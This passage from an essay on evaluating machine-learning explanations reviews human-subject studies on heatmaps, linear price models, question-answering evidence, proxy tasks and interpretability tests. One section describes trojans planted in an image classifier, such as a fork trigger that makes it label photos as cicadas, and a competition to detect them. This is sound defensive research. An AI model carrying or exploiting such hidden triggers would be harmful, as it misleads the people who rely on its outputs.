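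When the model was right, participants identified its prediction 69.2 percent of the time and the correct species 71.2 percent of the time. When it was wrong, they still identified its prediction 53.6 percent of the time, about twice as often as by guessing, but they chose the correct species only 26.4 percent of the time, close to chance. GradCAM would therefore have done fairly well in a forward prediction test on the images the model got wrong, where people most needed a warning.

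In another study, participants saw one prediction at a time with its heatmap and said whether they thought it was correct. They believed 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and suggest that explanations lead people to trust a model even when it is wrong. They may be right, but the study had no group without explanations, and people may tend to believe a classifier anyway.

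The participants were also poorly equipped to catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues chose bird species and left out their names to keep people from using prior knowledge. A heatmap can show that the model relied on the wing, but someone who knows nothing about birds can't tell whether the wing supports the model's prediction.

#### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a more familiar subject, the prices of New York apartments. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group estimated prices without help, and four groups had help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its coefficients as well. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The two versions of the model made the same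 rounded predictions on all but one of the test apartments, so almost the only difference among those four groups was how the researchers presented the model.

After practicing on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at predicting their model's outputs. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed those. On average, participants would have estimated prices more accurately by accepting the model's prediction.

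The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients had all the information they needed to spot the problem, but they corrected this prediction less than people who didn't see them.

A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results. The evidence of harm is less secure than the size of the experiments suggests, because it depends heavily on this one apartment, which the researchers invented, so it had no true price. For the other unusual apartment, which was real, showing the coefficients made people's price estimates less accurate but didn't significantly change how far those estimates were from the model's prediction.

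Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured how much they did so by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ is the revised one and m is the model's prediction. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1 million when the model predicts $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The clear two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature model had about the same influence. However, people who saw coefficients were better at correcting the model's mistakes than in the earlier experiments. In a fourth experiment, some participants saw a note identifying the odd apartments, and for them, showing the coefficients essentially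 no longer did harm.

Distraction is a plausible explanation, and it also fits the results for people who saw all eight coefficients. They had a complete and accurate description of the model but were the worst of the four groups at predicting its outputs.

#### Accepting or rejecting an answer

An experiment on question answering had a more encouraging result. Crowdworkers received 40 questions with answers from a system that searches Wikipedia, and accepted or rejected each answer. The system was right half the time. Workers gained 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Each of the seven conditions had 75 workers. In the explanation conditions, workers also saw the system's confidence, which the experimenters had adjusted to reflect how often the system was right.

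| What workers received with the answer | Format | Correct decisions | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Spoken | 57.2% | – |
| Confidence | Spoken | 68.1% | 40% |
| Confidence and a sentence of evidence | Spoken | 75.6% | 34% |
| Confidence and a paragraph of evidence | Spoken | 70.4% | – |
| Confidence and a summary written by a person | Spoken | 71.3% | – |
| Confidence and a sentence of evidence | On screen | 74.7% | 32% |
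| Confidence and a paragraph of evidence | On screen | 77.6% | 30% |

Hearing the sentence of evidence improved workers' decisions by 7.5 percentage points over confidence alone. The paragraph was the best explanation on screen but the worst when spoken, probably because listeners can't skip or reread. Since the words were identical, this is good evidence that how an explanation is presented matters.

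The comparison somewhat favours the explanations. The experimenters removed questions that the system had answered correctly but with evidence that didn't support the answer, which are the cases where evidence would have misled people. They also didn't test confidence alone on screen, so the on-screen figures combine the benefit of evidence with the benefit of reading.

The evidence helped people even though they learned little about the system from it. A worker who reads a passage about the wrong film can reject the answer without knowing why the system chose it. Such a passage might be very useful without helping anyone predict the system's answers to new questions. Conversely, the apartment buyers who were best at predicting the model's outputs got no better advice from it.

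### Prediction tasks as a substitute for real decisions

Doshi-Velez and Kim regarded forward prediction as a cheaper substitute for testing people on a real task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the substitute leads to the same conclusions. In both online experiments, participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. In the first, participants predicted what a simulated AI would decide. In the second, they decided for themselves, and in most conditions they saw the AI's recommendation.

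The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Its explanations were either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. One list included avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

Participants preferred and trusted the similar meals when they predicted the AI's decisions, but the ingredient lists when they made their own decisions. In the second task, though, they were better at recognising the AI's errors with the similar meals. A developer who had relied on people's preferences in this real task would have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching errors.

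Buçinca and colleagues argue that prediction tasks mislead because they force people to pay attention to the AI. Thinking takes effort, so someone making a decision may glance at the recommendation and ignore the explanation. The argument is convincing, but the reversal between the two experiments was in trust and preference, so it is weaker evidence against using prediction accuracy to choose an explanation method. The prediction task also had the weakness described earlier for accurate models. Participants saw the true fat content, so anyone who ignored the explanations and gave the correct answer would have matched the AI on 18 of the 24 meals.

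Even the real task can become artificial if the experimenter interferes. Buçinca and colleagues found that having participants in a third study speak their thoughts aloud while deciding may have made them think harder than they otherwise would.

### Finding planted flaws

A developer may also want an explanation to reveal a fault she doesn't yet know about. Researchers can test this by planting a fault and seeing whether people find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in an image classifier. A trojan makes the classifier give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a trigger. Four of the triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face, four were visual styles, such as the texture of jellybeans, and four were ordinary objects. One trojan made the classifier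 label some photographs containing a fork as cicadas.

The classifier's accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 percentage points. An ordinary forward prediction test would probably miss the trojans, because a participant could understand everything else about the classifier and score very well without seeing a trigger.

The researchers tested nine methods that create or select images likely to produce the suspicious output. They showed the images from each method to 100 people, and those from all nine together to another 100. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. They were right 47 percent of the time with the best single method and 49 percent with all nine together, not a significant difference.

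Results varied greatly between trojans. With the best method, 98 percent of people identified the fork, but 1 percent did with a close variant of that method. No method worked reliably for the visual styles. Casper and colleagues separately tested 16 methods that highlight parts of an existing image, using pictures that already contained the trigger. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector.

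Because the researchers planted the trigger, they know the correct answer, which is seldom possible with a real fault. Participants also can't rely on common sense to succeed, since nobody expects a classifier to label forks as cicadas. However, the task leaves out much of what makes debugging hard. The methods started from the trojan's output, and participants only had to say which of eight options the images reminded them of. A real developer may not know that there is a fault, let alone have a list that includes its cause. Casper and colleagues also point out that classifiers learn trojans unusually strongly, which may make them easier to find than natural faults.

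In a 2024 competition, competitors had to identify four secret trojans without the list of options. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that two of the five entries identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of the two also set a new record on the original 12 trojans, though visual styles remained hard to find. The competitors guessed the secret triggers themselves, so this part of the competition showed what experts could do with their own methods.

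Both successful entries compared the faulty classifier with a clean one, which is a sensible strategy when a clean version exists. But a developer who has trained only one model, and suspects that it learned something odd from its data, has nothing to compare it with.

### Readers who already know the subject

Gonzalez and Søgaard hid the task so that participants couldn't answer from their own knowledge. One objection is that real users have such knowledge and need it to make use of an explanation. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and its heatmap covers a label that one hospital prints in the corner. A doctor would see that something is wrong, because the label isn't part of the patient. A participant who doesn't know what the images are or what the classifier looks for would see only a highlighted corner. The explanation could therefore score zero in an experiment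 with a hidden task, even though it might prevent serious mistakes.

Gonzalez and Søgaard themselves suggest that LIME works by adding to what people already believe. If explanations generally work this way, the objection is stronger, because hiding the task removes half of the mechanism. Kim and colleagues, who also tried to exclude prior knowledge, say that an ideal evaluation would involve experts or real users, such as bird experts using a bird classifier.

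But an experimenter who lets people use their knowledge can't tell what the explanation contributed. The doctor might have predicted the classifier's output from the X-ray alone, or the heatmap might have helped her find the disease without revealing anything about the classifier. Hiding the task removes both possibilities, so any remaining gain must come from the examples and the explanation.

This is a good reason to run the test, but it assumes that an explanation makes a contribution of its own, which stays the same whoever reads it. That need not be true. Suppose an experiment had these results:

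| | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who don't know the task | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| Participants who know the task | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

The 2 points measure how much the explanation helps people without knowledge. They understate its value to people with knowledge, because most of the benefit appears only when people have both the knowledge and the explanation. The experimenter needs all four figures, and should also check that the informed participants were predicting the model's mistakes, not just finding correct answers more often.

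Which gain matters more depends on who will use the explanation. A researcher who studies one of the thousands of features inside a language model doesn't know the rule behind it, so a hidden task is a fair imitation of her work. A doctor or loan officer knows what the model is for, so for them a hidden task is mainly useful for diagnosing problems with the explanation. If an explanation helps only informed readers, the developer should find out whether those readers are combining it with what they know or just reading their own opinions into it.

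### Human tests recommended in 2026

Barez and colleagues propose five criteria for evaluating explanations of a model's internal mechanisms. They want researchers to measure an explanation's causal validity, whether the importance it assigns to each component matches that component's effect, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether its findings hold under changes such as a new random seed, and whether people can understand and use it. They criticise current research for rewarding persuasive explanations without checking that they are faithful.

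They recommend four tasks for human participants:

- **Prediction:** people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without an explanation.
- **Identification:** people see an error and try to find its cause, and the experimenter records their accuracy and time.
- **Intervention:** people propose a repair, and the experimenter checks whether it works.
- **Agreement:** several people write their own explanations, for example of the texts that activate a feature, and the experimenter measures how well these agree.

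The score for the prediction task is how much the explanation improves accuracy, as in the Reverse Turing Test. The score for repairs is how much the explanation raises the probability that people fix an error.

Barez and colleagues recommend no safeguards against belief bias, such as hiding the task or scoring the model's mistakes separately. This omission matters most when the model is nearly always right. They do warn that expertise can distort results, because an explanation that is clear to a researcher may be unclear to a specialist in the subject, and vice versa. They also present their framework as a starting point and note that human studies are slow and expensive.

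The identification and intervention tasks test abilities that the Reverse Turing Test does not. In the loan example, a participant could predict 90 percent of the decisions and still propose the wrong repair, such as removing income from the application form, which would leave the classifier rejecting everyone south of the river.

### Choosing a test

An experimenter should decide what she wants to know about an explanation before choosing a test:

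| Question | Test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Can people predict the model's outputs with it? | Forward prediction | Accuracy with and without explanations |
| Do people know where the model goes wrong? | Forward prediction that includes enough of the model's mistakes | Accuracy on those mistakes alone |
| Can people learn from it without knowing the task? | Reverse Turing Test with a hidden task | Gain in accuracy, and whether participants can state the rule |
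| Does it show what would change an output? | Counterfactual prediction | Accuracy on altered inputs for which rival explanations imply different outputs |
| Does it describe the model's internal computation? | Replacing or swapping internal activity | Agreement between the predicted and actual effects |
| Do people know when to rely on the model? | Accepting or rejecting its outputs | Share of correct and of wrong outputs accepted |
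| Do people make better decisions with it? | The real task with its intended users | Decisions without the model, with its output alone, and with the explanation added |
| Can people find an unknown fault with it? | A planted flaw | Share of people who identify the flaw, preferably without a list of options |
| Can people repair the model with it? | Proposing and testing repairs | Share of errors fixed with and without explanations |
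| Do different people understand it in the same way? | Independent interpretations | Agreement between people, such as Cohen's kappa |
| Do people find it convincing? | Ratings | Ratings, without treating them as evidence of understanding |
| Could people mistake it for a human explanation? | Source identification | d′ |
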